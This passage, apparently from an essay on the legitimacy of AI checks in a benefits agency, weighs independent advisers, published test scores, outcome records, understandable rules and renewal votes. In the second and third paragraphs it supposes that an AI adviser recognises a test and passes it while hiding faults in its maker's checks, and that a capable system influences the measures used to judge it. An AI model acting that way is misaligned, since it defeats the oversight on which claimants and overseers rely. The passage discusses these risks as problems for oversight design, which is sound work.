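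Claimants would be less likely to miss such a right if they had several advisers from different companies. Because models share so many errors, five advisers would amount to far fewer than five independent opinions. But one good adviser may be enough, because the advisers do not have to vote and a fault is often easier to verify than to find. If one adviser notices that the agency ignores correct lone objections, it can direct the association to the log, and the tribunal can count the cases without trusting any adviser.

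Claimants would remain exposed to faults that every adviser missed or that nobody could verify. To measure that gap, the legislature could have every adviser on the market review twenty sample arrangements with known faults, then publish the scores. An adviser might recognise the test and pass it, but still not report faults in its own maker's checks, so claimants would be wise to use at least one adviser whose maker has no stake in the case.

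People could also judge the checks by their results. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People may be able to tell whether it does from its record, without understanding its reasoning. Claimants could look at how many households lost their homes after a wrongful stop, as long as someone other than the agency counted them. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for AI in government, but thinks it becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between AI and people grows. A very capable system could anticipate and influence the measures people use. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those measures capture what people care about.

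Results are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Even if the chance of a disaster were 26% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of going ten years without one. Results also don't show who can change the rules, which is the only difference between the open and closed versions of the agency.

A stricter approach would require that people can understand the rules connecting the checkers, though the checkers themselves could be as complicated as their makers liked. The legislature could test this by describing ten files to a randomly chosen panel and asking its members to predict what the arrangement would do with each. If most could not, the agency would have to simplify the rules.

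An arrangement simple enough for people to follow may miss more errors. If the best arrangement that nobody could follow missed 5 of every 1,000 wrongful stops and the best one that people could follow missed 8, three more households would lose their money. Claimants might well accept that in return for control, but engineers defending an electricity grid against AI agents, and the people who depend on the grid, might not accept a similar loss of accuracy. Rost also recommends limiting AI authority to fields where people can assess the outcomes.

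Limiting the rules to what people can understand reduces the configurer's power more than the other replies do, because that power lies mainly in the rules that connect the checkers. It also preserves people's ability to understand the rules, which notice, evidence and hearings all depend on. Independent advisers and good records would still help people predict what understandable rules will do.

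People who cannot judge an arrangement can still refuse to renew it, if refusing leaves them with one they understand. A puzzled voter in Michigan could vote no and keep a familiar constitution. A renewal vote on the agency's checks could give claimants similar security if a no vote brought back an older, simpler arrangement in which caseworkers decided the disputed stops. The agency would have to keep enough trained caseworkers to run it. If it let them all go, claimants would have to choose between checks they could not understand and no checks at all.
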